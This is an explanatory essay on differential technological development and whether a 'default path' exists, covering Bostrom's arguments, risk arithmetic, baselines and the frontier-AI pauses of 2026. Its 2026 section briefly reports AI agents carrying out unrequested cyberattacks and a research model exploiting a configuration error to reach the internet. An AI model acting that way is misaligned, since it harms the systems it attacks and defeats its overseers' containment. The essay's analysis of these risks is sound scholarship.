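# Differential technological progress and whether there is a default path

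## What differential technological progress is and why the order of arrival matters

Differential technological development is a strategy in which governments, funders and researchers try to slow down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up ones that lower it, so that a protection exists before the danger it guards against, or at least not long after. The strategy comes from the study of existential risk, the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its advocates have applied it to engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and, most of all in recent years, artificial intelligence. It rests on the view that people may be unable to decide whether a technology arrives at all, but may still have some influence over when it arrives and what else exists by then.

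Advocates often describe this kind of work as a departure from a "default path", the course technology would take if nobody intervened. It is far from clear whether such a course exists, and the answer affects which research is worth doing first. The question only makes sense once we have stated the strategy precisely and explained why the order in which technologies arrive should matter.

### The definition and how it widened

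The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) to describe "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he worried about tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the offensive version, because a secret that many people share is very hard to contain. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them. *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum,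 points out that Bostrom offered this approach as an alternative to slowing all technology. Technology can lower risk as well as raise it, so a general slowdown would also delay protections.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, a 2020 introduction on the same forum, he wanted policymakers to "attend to the relative speed with which different technologies are developed" and added that it matters who develops a technology and in what context. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) states the principle as an instruction: "Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", particularly any that "raise the level of existential risk", and accelerate beneficial ones, "especially those that reduce the existential risks posed by nature or by other technologies".

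The newer wording differs only slightly from the 2002 version, but it changes which technologies the principle covers. The 2002 sentence was about the *implementation* of technologies, while the newer one is about their *development*, which includes laboratory work that nobody has deployed. The principle now mentions existential risk explicitly, whereas in 2002 that was the subject of the whole paper. It also includes natural risks, so a system for deflecting asteroids gets priority alongside a vaccine against an engineered virus, even though the asteroid system counters no other technology. In 2019 Bostrom also broadened the principle to cover technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it.

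These versions are all about technology, but some of the things that might make a dangerous technology safer are not technologies in the ordinary sense. In a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, Michael Aird traced how the idea was broadened to include them. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), which argued that a good outcome from very advanced AI also seems to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone builds it. The paper therefore recommended *differential intellectual progress*, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", which includes Bostrom's principle as a special case. For AI, this would mean that work on safety, including its philosophical problems, outpaces work on capability, and that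 the first superhuman systems are safe.

Aird then dropped the word "intellectual" and proposed to define *differential progress* as "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments". This wider category includes changes that need few new ideas, such as a country adopting democracy when its people already know what democracy is. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad, so the growth of nationalism could count as risk-increasing progress. Aird's lists of risk-reducing and risk-increasing examples both include economic growth, because people disagree so much about its effect. He also distinguished differential progress from doing good in general. Handing out bednets may be excellent without changing any catastrophic risk, while holding back a very slightly risky technology could count as differential progress and still be a mistake if the technology would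 make people much better off.

The distinction between the narrow and wide versions has blurred since then. According to the EA Forum entry, by 2019 Bostrom was counting institutional designs, ideologies and concepts as technology. Under that usage, the two versions include nearly the same things.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's case for the strategy has four premises, and they are not equally secure.

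The first, which he called the *technological completion conjecture* in 2014, is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular designs, so if engineers leave one route to a capability unexplored, another may do. It also doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive, which leaves room for a strategy about timing. The gaps can be long. People first flew in a hot-air balloon in 1783, many centuries after the first paper lanterns that rise on the same principle, and the conjecture is compatible with a delay of that size.

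Opponents of research restrictions often argue that cutting funds for a technology is futile because somebody will develop it anyway. Bostrom rejected this argument. *Differential technological development* reproduces his observation that researchers almost never make it when a government proposes to *raise* their funding, although it would apply just as well, since colleagues abroad would do the work in any case. Self-serving bias could explain this, but so could national interest. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger harm H to everybody. If H will happen regardless, even a fairly altruistic country may decide to develop the technology to gain B.

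Bostrom later made a similar point about scientists who reason that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. He argued that such scientists overlook their own effect on when the discovery is made. If their efforts really made no difference to the date, they would be wasting time and resources, and should stop for that reason. This is a good answer to the claim that one scientist's choice makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the effect on the date is large. For one researcher in a crowded field, it is probably small.

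The second premise is that bans are not fully effective. Bostrom thought that, with many independent powers and limited surveillance, it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work well enough even if some people break it, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

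Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this gives up on bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off. He also cites nuclear power. Public opposition never stopped it altogether, but it plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making development too expensive, without a direct legal ban. Nielsen argues that this expense doesn't show those technologies never had large commercial potential, because commercial potential is not intrinsic to a technology and public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. He adds that proliferation is sometimes slower than Bostrom suggested. ASML has a near-monopoly on advanced machines for printing computer chips, which the United States has used to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen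 guesses that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

Nielsen seems right about this, but his point does little to weaken the argument, because the second premise only has to establish that a ban will not hold forever. An imperfect ban still delays the dangerous technology, which is half of the strategy. Bostrom treated restrictions this way in one of his 2002 scenarios, where he wanted states to limit the uses of advanced nanotechnology until countermeasures were ready, with thorough monitoring and, if necessary, by force. By 2019 he regarded a halt to all invention as hopeless but favoured giving up particularly dangerous directions, such as research on enriching uranium with lasers. The remaining disagreement is about cases where a single breach is enough to defeat a ban, since a ban that binds nine developers out of ten may then cause very little delay.

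The next claim is that people have power over the rate of development and potentially over the sequence. Bostrom added in parentheses that the extent of this power depends on how one defines "we". A large government can fund a field or cut off its funding. A laboratory can choose its own projects and not much else. Humanity as a whole could change almost anything if it acted together, but it rarely does. The premise is therefore strong for some actors and weak for others, and a plan that suits a coalition of states may be far beyond the means of a charitable foundation.

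The last premise is that the order in which technologies arrive affects risk. Bostrom argued that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, protective technologies should ideally come before destructive ones. Where that is impossible, the gap should be short, so that other countermeasures (or luck) can cover it. When a technology arrives also determines what kind of society receives it. Bostrom acknowledged that reordering cannot remove the vulnerability if a protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack keeps its advantage even once technology is fully mature. People also disagree about which technologies are protective, and missile shields are a standard example.

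### Risks that build up and risks that come all at once

How much the order matters depends on the kind of risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) explains the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's 2014 book. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from a transition, and it spikes during or just after the transition and then ends. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, as a step risk. The transition ends either in catastrophe or with a safe superintelligence that can remove most of the other risks.

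The distinction helps explain why Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended, in the name of differential technological development, getting superintelligence early, before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and by speeding up nanotechnology it could shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help with uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, which might turn out to be the better route to superintelligence.

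Suppose, using invented figures, that nanotechnology carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% chance, and that a superintelligence which turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Superintelligence should therefore come first, even though it is the more dangerous of the two. But this assumes that the risk from superintelligence stays at 30% however long superintelligence is delayed. If the extra years let safety researchers reduce that risk to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, and that order becomes the safer one.

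In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still preferred that superintelligence arrive before other very dangerous technologies, but he made this condition explicit. He thought there were good reasons to expect the risk of the transition to fall over the decades, in which case delay could be better. He also judged that the state risks of remaining in the pre-AI world were low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's chapter on technology strategy. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and he wonders how much the label simply follows whatever danger people are discussing at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. He also doubts the reasoning itself, because a superintelligence that helps attackers more than defenders would make the situation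 worse.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, would reduce that by about one percentage point. Delaying superintelligence is then worthwhile as long as all other existential risks together add less than a percentage point per year. Natural risks are far smaller, at about 0.0001% a year on the estimates he uses. The main danger in waiting comes from risks that people create, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese calls his AI figures very uncertain, and they are one author's guesses from 2022, so the method of comparison is more useful than the result.

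*Superintelligence 27* summarises Kenzi Amodei's argument that waiting is more dangerous than it looks. Astronomers can see an enormous number of stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between the birth of a star and the colonisation of space must be extremely hard to get past. If that step lies in humanity's future, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible as its makers. It is more likely to be something that arrives before AI, and in that case the state risks deserve more weight. One participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading through space. The hard step may also lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life, and then the argument gives no reason to hurry.

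Another complication is *technology coupling*, Bostrom's term for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another. His best-known example is whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a brain that runs on a computer. Some people would like emulations to arrive before other forms of advanced AI, because they think the performance of emulations is better understood and that emulations might inherit human values. But the research may instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying anyone's mind, and Bostrom thought this would probably be bad. Even if emulations did come first, a second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow. According to the guide's summary, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the combined risk of both is unclear. In a simpler case of one technology advancing another,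 faster computer hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers build it with less understanding of what they are building.

In 2019 Bostrom compared inventions to balls in an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others after it. How much anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive depends heavily on how strongly they are linked. If speeding up a protective technology also brings the dangerous one forward by the same number of years, the time between them stays the same.

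### A worked example

A simple example with invented figures shows how order affects a state risk. A dangerous technology carries a 2% risk of catastrophe in each year that it exists without its protection, and no risk once the protection arrives. The chance of getting through one unprotected year is 0.98, so the chance of getting through *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ, and the total risk is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Schedule | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
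|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | about 33% |
| Protection hurried | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | about 10% |
| Danger delayed | Year 25 | Year 30 | 5 | about 10% |
| Both five years earlier | Year 5 | Year 25 | 20 | about 33% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | about 18% |

The risk depends on how many years pass between the arrival of the dangerous technology and the arrival of the protective one. Bringing the protection forward by fifteen years therefore reduces the risk as much as delaying the danger by fifteen years, while bringing both forward by the same number of years doesn't change it. Doubling the speed of all technological development does reduce the risk, even though the order of arrival stays the same, because it halves the time between the two.

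That last step assumes that the risk stays at 2% a year however fast technology develops, as it might if the danger depended only on something like the number of malicious people who make an attempt each year. If a world that develops technology twice as fast also produces twice as many dangerous attempts per year, the yearly risk becomes 4%, which comes to about 34% over ten years, and developing all technology faster no longer reduces the total risk.

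The same arithmetic illustrates Nielsen's point about imperfect bans. A ban that never fully works but halves the yearly risk, from 2% to 1%, lowers the total risk over the original twenty years to about 18%, as much as doubling the speed of everything did. The arithmetic also illustrates his doubt about early superintelligence. If a superintelligence brings the protection forward from year 30 to year 25 but brings the danger forward from year 10 to year 2, the exposed period grows to 23 years and the total risk to about 37%.

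A step risk behaves differently. If the technology carries a single 20% chance of catastrophe when it arrives and none afterwards, only a protection that exists before then can help. One that comes in year 15 is as useless as one that comes in year 30, because both come after the event. Moving both dates forward by five years leaves the risk at 20%, and so does doubling the speed of everything, provided that preparation speeds up too. But some preparation may need calendar time, since treaties take years to negotiate and institutions adapt slowly. In that case a faster world reaches the transition less prepared, and general acceleration increases the risk.

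### Three meanings of "slower"

The example also separates some things that people run together when they say that a technology should come more slowly.

They may be thinking of *ordering*, and want the technology to come after another specific development. For example, a biologist might want cheap benchtop DNA printers to appear only after there is a reliable way to screen what people print. A longer wait matters here only because it makes it more likely that the screening comes first.

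Or they may want *gradualness*, an arrival in many small steps. If the dangerous technology in the example appears in a weak form in year 10, with a yearly risk of 1%, and reaches its full 2% only in year 20, the total risk over the twenty exposed years falls from about 33% to about 26%. People can also see roughly what is coming from the weak early versions, so they may start on the protection sooner.

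The remaining meaning is *distance in time*, a later date for its own sake. This would not change the risk in the table, because moving both technologies back equally leaves the gap between them the same. It helps if the world is getting better at coping for other reasons, which Bostrom gave in 2019 as a ground for delaying the riskiest developments. Suppose that improving institutions cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1% from year 20 onwards. On the starting schedule, half the exposed years fall before the improvement and half after it, and the total risk is about 26%. If both technologies arrive ten years later, all twenty exposed years fall after the improvement, and the total is about 18%. This kind of delay is less targeted than a better order, but it is also less fragile, since it allows time for protections that nobody has thought of yet.

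The three call for different policies. A funder who cares about ordering can simply support the protective technology, but one who cares about distance has to slow the dangerous technology and may have little use for a forecast of which of two inventions will come first.

### Is it good for everything to go faster?

Paul Christiano argued in "On Progress and Prosperity" (2014) that speeding up progress in general, as many people want to do, matters much less in the long run. He accepted that economic and technological growth have gone together with large gains in the quality of life. But resources are finite, he reasoned, so material progress must eventually level off, probably long before human society ends. Our distant descendants will be equally well off materially whether humanity reaches that level a little earlier or a little later. *Differential technological development* quotes a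 thought experiment in which someone magically replaces the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The next hundred years go much better for the people living through them, and afterwards the same things happen as before, a century sooner.

A rough calculation compares the value of speeding up progress with that of reducing extinction risk. Let *v(t)* be the value of year *t*. Jumping ahead by *a* years skips the next *a* years of history and, if the date of humanity's end stays the same, adds *a* years at the end. The net gain is about *a* × (*v* at the plateau − *v* now). Suppose the future lasts a million years and we jump ahead by a hundred. The gain is then at most 0.01% of the future's total value. Cutting the chance of early extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1%, a hundred times as much. A commenter on the forum objected that growing knowledge lets people get ever more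 value from the same barrel of oil. That pushes the plateau further away, perhaps very far, but Christiano's argument requires only that a plateau exists.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has also endorsed Bostrom's principle, argued in "On the Value of Advancing Progress" (2024) that whether advancing progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If something outside human control causes the end, the calculation above stands and there is a gain. If a technology causes it, such as a weapon that humanity reaches at a certain stage, the jump brings the end closer by the same *a* years, and the skipped years are lost with no gain at the end to make up for them. Ord concluded that the case for advancing progress stays weak until people better understand how progress affects the timing of humanity's end, and that the alternative is to advance some kinds of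 progress relative to others.

In the table, Ord's second possibility is the row in which both technologies come five years earlier. The risk is still about 33%, and any catastrophe comes five years sooner. The row in which everything runs twice as fast is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. A jump doesn't change the intervals between later events, but a lasting increase in speed shortens them, which reduces any state risk that builds up with calendar time. General progress can therefore reduce existential risk without changing the order in which technologies arrive. Whether it does so on balance depends on how much of the total risk comes from states and how much from steps, and on whether the yearly risk rises as progress speeds up. People who give most weight to those alive today have another reason to want faster progress, because advanced medicine might save some of them. *Superintelligence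 27* cautions that this reason weakens once society has a modest chance of greatly extending lives, since the same people then have far more to lose in a catastrophe.

### The missing comparison

The example was easy to work through because it gave a schedule, with the danger arriving in year 10 and the protection in year 30, and every improvement could be measured against those dates. Nobody has such a schedule for real technologies.

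Part of the strategy doesn't depend on a default path. The gap between a danger and its protection is the time between two dates in a single history, and anyone can want it to be short without knowing what would have happened otherwise. But "retard" and "accelerate" are comparative verbs, and a funder who wants to know what a grant achieved must compare the history that contains the grant with one that does not. If the protection arrives in year 15 and would have arrived then anyway, the grant did not accelerate it, even if the technologies arrived in a good order. Bostrom does not specify in any of his wordings what that other history is.

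## What "the default path" can mean

People who talk about the default path usually mean whatever will happen unless somebody intervenes. This definition leaves open who would intervene, what counts as intervening, and whether "will happen" is a prediction or just an extended trend line. Depending on how they answer these questions, people use the term for at least five different paths.

### Five senses

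One meaning of "the default path" is the most probable future. To identify it, we would sort the possible futures into groups and estimate each group's probability from everything known today. The default path is the group with the highest probability, so it depends partly on how we group the futures. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that AI companies race on without a break, a 35% chance that they slow down voluntarily, and a 25% chance that they slow down because a law makes them. The unbroken race is the most likely of the three. But if we combine the two kinds of slowdown, slowing down becomes the most likely at 60%, even though the underlying estimates haven't changed.

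The default path can also mean the continuation of present trends. An analyst picks a quantity, fits a curve to its past values and extends the curve, assuming that the same causes will keep operating. The result depends on which quantity the analyst picks and how far back the data go. A forecaster may accept that the trend is real and still expect it not to continue.

Economists are more likely to mean the technologies that firms would develop in pursuit of profit if no government tried to change the outcome. Models of directed technical change describe such a path. Policy is hard to remove completely, because contracts, patents and liability are law too, so anyone who uses this sense has to specify which policies to take away. The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), holds both that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that "the arc of any emerging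 technology bends toward money". These claims are compatible because regulation changes which technologies are profitable.

A default path can also be what happens if one group does not act. Defining it requires specifying the group, a set of actions and a starting date. The path is then what would follow if the group took none of those actions and everyone else responded to that inaction. In debates about AI, the default path in this sense is usually what happens if people worried about safety do nothing.

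In the remaining sense, the default is the course that people may follow without giving a special reason, while anyone who wants to depart from it must justify doing so. Courts treat acquittal this way. A default in this sense need not be likely. For example, a town without burglaries needs no justification, but nobody predicts one.

Arguments about technology often switch between these meanings. For example, someone shows that a race is probable and then demands a justification from those who want to slow it. They are treating the race as acceptable because it is probable, which requires a separate premise.

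### Frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a good test case because so many people tried to change its course in 2026. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security standards. In September the company again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October,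 according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown. He called it "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment, though he didn't want to halt training. Two days later, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), President Donald Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology.

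Anthropic went further on its own at the end of November. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a new model and using it for research on the next model's capabilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security, and that Amodei denied that any security incident had caused the delay.

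The five senses give different answers about where frontier AI was heading at that point, and about whether a voluntary pause is a departure.

| Sense of "default path" | Course of frontier AI from late 2026 | Is a voluntary pause a departure? |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable future | Fast progress, short voluntary pauses, little binding law | No, pauses are part of it |
| Continued trend | The pace since summer 2026, or the slower pace before it | Yes, if it is long enough to bend the curve |
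| Markets without policy | A race for customers, with computing power on sale to anyone | Disputed |
| Nobody worried about safety acts | Probably somewhat later development, with fewer safeguards | Yes, in most cases |
| No special justification needed | Unrestricted development, or none until it is shown to be safe | Depends on who owes the reasons |

The entry for the most probable future is a judgement, but the news supports it. Garekar wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new Democratic majority in Congress may have made a law more likely, but notes that Trump can veto it.

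The trend in AI progress is hard to identify. Amodei believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If he is right, a curve fitted to the past five years will soon differ greatly from one fitted to the past five months, and there is no better reason to call one of them the trend than the other.

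The United States did not have markets without policy, even under a president who refused to slow AI down. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that days before Trump's November speech, his government had moved to stop data centres in several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced American chips. Without policy, the data centres would presumably have sold them that access. It is unclear whether markets alone would also have produced the pauses. Karpf expects "the worst possible outcomes" from companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Amodei, by contrast, thinks competition can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those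 companies nearly always took more interest in the practice afterwards. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

Imagining a default path without the people who worried about safety requires rewriting a good deal of history. If nobody had ever taken the danger of superhuman AI seriously, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist. Language models might have come years later, from cloud-computing firms that sold them for back-office work and left safeguards to the customer. When an automated agent did something harmful, the vendor would add a monitoring dashboard, and nobody would call for a pause. Eventually the firms would notice that larger models earn more money, and they would scale up quickly on the better chips of the late 2020s. They would reach dangerous systems not long after the real world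 does, with hardly any safety research to draw on.

That story is fiction, and a more conservative one is about as believable. In the conservative version, the world of 2025 looks much like the real one, perhaps six months to a year behind and with less work on alignment, because so many other people already wanted thinking machines that a few absences wouldn't have changed the general direction. In both versions, removing the people who worried about AI also removes some of what sped the technology up, since they founded or inspired companies that accelerated it. "What happens if safety advocates do nothing" therefore describes a world with slower AI progress as well as less safety work.

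People openly disagree about whether those who build AI or those who would restrict it must justify themselves, and forecasts and trend lines can't settle who is right. Trump puts the burden on those who would restrict it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders put it on the builders. They have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI moved partway toward their view internally when it began to demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

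### A forecast already contains the steering

The most probable future differs from what would happen if nobody steered, because a forecast made with all the available evidence includes evidence about how people react to danger. Anyone who predicted the course of AI in June 2026 by assuming that companies would never stop a training run was wrong by August.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that companies and governments will respond to the warning signs, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if they respond and 50% if they don't. The forecast is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%. The 50% figure applies only if they don't respond, which is the less likely case in this example.

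If a campaign raises the chance of a response from 60% to 80%, the risk falls to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%, which is 8 percentage points lower than without the campaign. Campaigners who measured from the world without a response would claim 32 points and take credit for what others were going to do anyway.

### The baseline of an action

The campaign example didn't use a default path for the world. It used two numbers, the risk with the campaign and the risk without it, and the same method works for any action:

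value of an action = expected value of the world with it − expected value of the world without it

The second term is the *baseline of the action*. It includes what other people would do if this actor didn't take the action, and what the actor would do instead. A foundation that turns down one grant still has the money, so its baseline includes the next grant on the list. Every actor needs a baseline for each decision, but the formula doesn't require a single path as everyone's baseline.

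An action's effect can be very different from its apparent size, as Anthropic's measures of November 2026 show. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports what the group's model implies about them. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period, if it stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress, delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly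 all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

These are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on one group's view of how AI speeds up research. The method is still sound, because it compares two runs of a model that differ in a single action and both include everyone else's behaviour. Someone who treated Anthropic's original training schedule as the default path would have put the delay's effect at six weeks, roughly fourteen to twenty times the model's figure.

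Amodei himself uses an action's baseline when he explains why he founded Anthropic. He reasoned that the company could reduce the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we ...". He admits a tension, since a leading company can pull others towards better practice but also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the benefit outweighs the harm and argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

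The decision to found Anthropic is easy to confuse with the decision to carry on in 2026, but they have different baselines. The baseline for founding it is a history without Anthropic, while the baseline for carrying on is a world in which Anthropic stops now, after its rivals have already sped up. Founding the company could have raised the risk while carrying on lowers it, or the reverse, so evidence about one decision doesn't settle the other.

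### Who "we" are

Bostrom's remark about how one defines "we" applies to baselines too, because a larger "we" has fewer things it must take as given.

Imagine two companies, again with invented figures. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if either of them races and 10% if both slow down. A company that expects its rival to race cannot lower the risk by slowing down alone. If it expects its rival to slow down, slowing down too lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. The same is true for the rival, so when both slow down, each can truthfully claim the full 20 points, although together they have lowered the risk by only 20. Both claims are correct because each company's baseline holds the other's behaviour fixed. We therefore cannot add up the effects of separate actions and expect the total to be a distance from some common default.

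Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Anthropic has almost no influence over what China does, but the American government has more. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If the two governments acted together, whether somebody else builds it would depend mostly on their own choices.

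The claim that "AI will come anyway" can be true when the actor is a single company and false when the actor is a coalition that includes it. It is hard to estimate what others would do in a particular case, but the question has an answer once someone has specified the actor.

### Rival baselines in the theory of harm

Philosophers face a similar choice when they define harm. Most agree that harm makes a person worse off, but they disagree about which baseline to compare against.

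On the counterfactual account, an act harms you if you are worse off than you would have been without it. This is the action baseline under another name, and it has a well-known problem. If two arsonists independently set fire to opposite ends of a barn, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, then on this account neither arsonist harmed the farmer, because the other's fire would have destroyed the barn anyway. A company in a race can similarly excuse releasing a dangerous model by saying that a competitor would otherwise have released one just as bad.

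A historical account of harm compares how well off someone is after an act with how well off they were before it. On this account both arsonists did harm, but a doctor who slows a fatal illness also appears to have done harm, since the patient is worse off than before the treatment. Similarly, OpenAI's August pause would look harmful if AI was more dangerous at the end of the two weeks than at the start, even if the pause had prevented something worse.

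Moralised accounts compare your situation with the one you would be in if the other person had done their duty. They handle the arsonists and the doctor easily. But we must already know what people's duties are to use a moralised baseline, so it cannot help us find out whether a company ought to slow down.

In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and he noticed that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. A company's voluntary training pause can be described in the same two ways. It is a favour to the public compared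 with what the company was going to do, but if the company has a duty not to train unsafe models, it has only stopped doing wrong for a while.

These accounts concern blame and compensation, which a funder can usually leave aside. The counterfactual comparison is the right one for deciding where to spend money, even in the barn case. Sending a second fire brigade makes no difference if the first puts out the fire before it arrives, though the second may still deserve thanks.

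### The status quo and the reversal test

Some of the appeal of a default path may come from *status quo bias*, a preference for the existing state of affairs because it exists. Bostrom and Toby Ord, in "The Reversal Test" (2006), describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then exchange it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. If they had chosen by taste alone, we would expect far more to have traded.

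Their test applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall. If the person thinks lowering it would be bad too, they have to explain why the present value happens to be better than the values on either side. A good explanation might be that the quantity has adapted to its surroundings over a long time, or that changing it is costly or risky in itself. Without a good explanation, bias becomes a likely reason for the person's view.

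Bostrom and Ord designed the test for human cognitive enhancement, but it suits the pace of AI quite well. Someone who opposes both slowing frontier research by a fifth and speeding it up by a fifth should explain why today's pace is better than either. That pace resulted from chip supplies, investors' hopes and, in 2026, a series of security failures, and nobody chose it for its safety. The test is less of a problem for Trump, who would presumably welcome faster progress, and for Amodei, who wants a slower pace and has given reasons for it, though passing the test doesn't make either of them right.

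They added a second version for people who insist that the present value is best. Suppose a chip shortage is about to slow AI by a third, and a subsidy would exactly cancel the effect. A defender of the present pace should want the subsidy. When the shortage later ends, keeping the subsidy would make the pace faster than it was originally. If the defender would still rather keep it, that is a strong reason to think the subsidy would have been good without any shortage. A defender who would withdraw it is consistent, but still has to explain what is special about the old pace.

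When a technology is already advancing, it isn't obvious what the status quo is. For example, a hypothetical index of AI capability might have risen by 10 points last year and by 20 this year, to 100. Keeping the *level* constant means 100 next year, a complete pause, which Trump refuses to consider. Keeping the *speed* constant means 120. Keeping the *acceleration* constant means a rise of 30, to 130. Someone who says "let things go on as they are" could mean any of these.

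### Warnings as conditional forecasts

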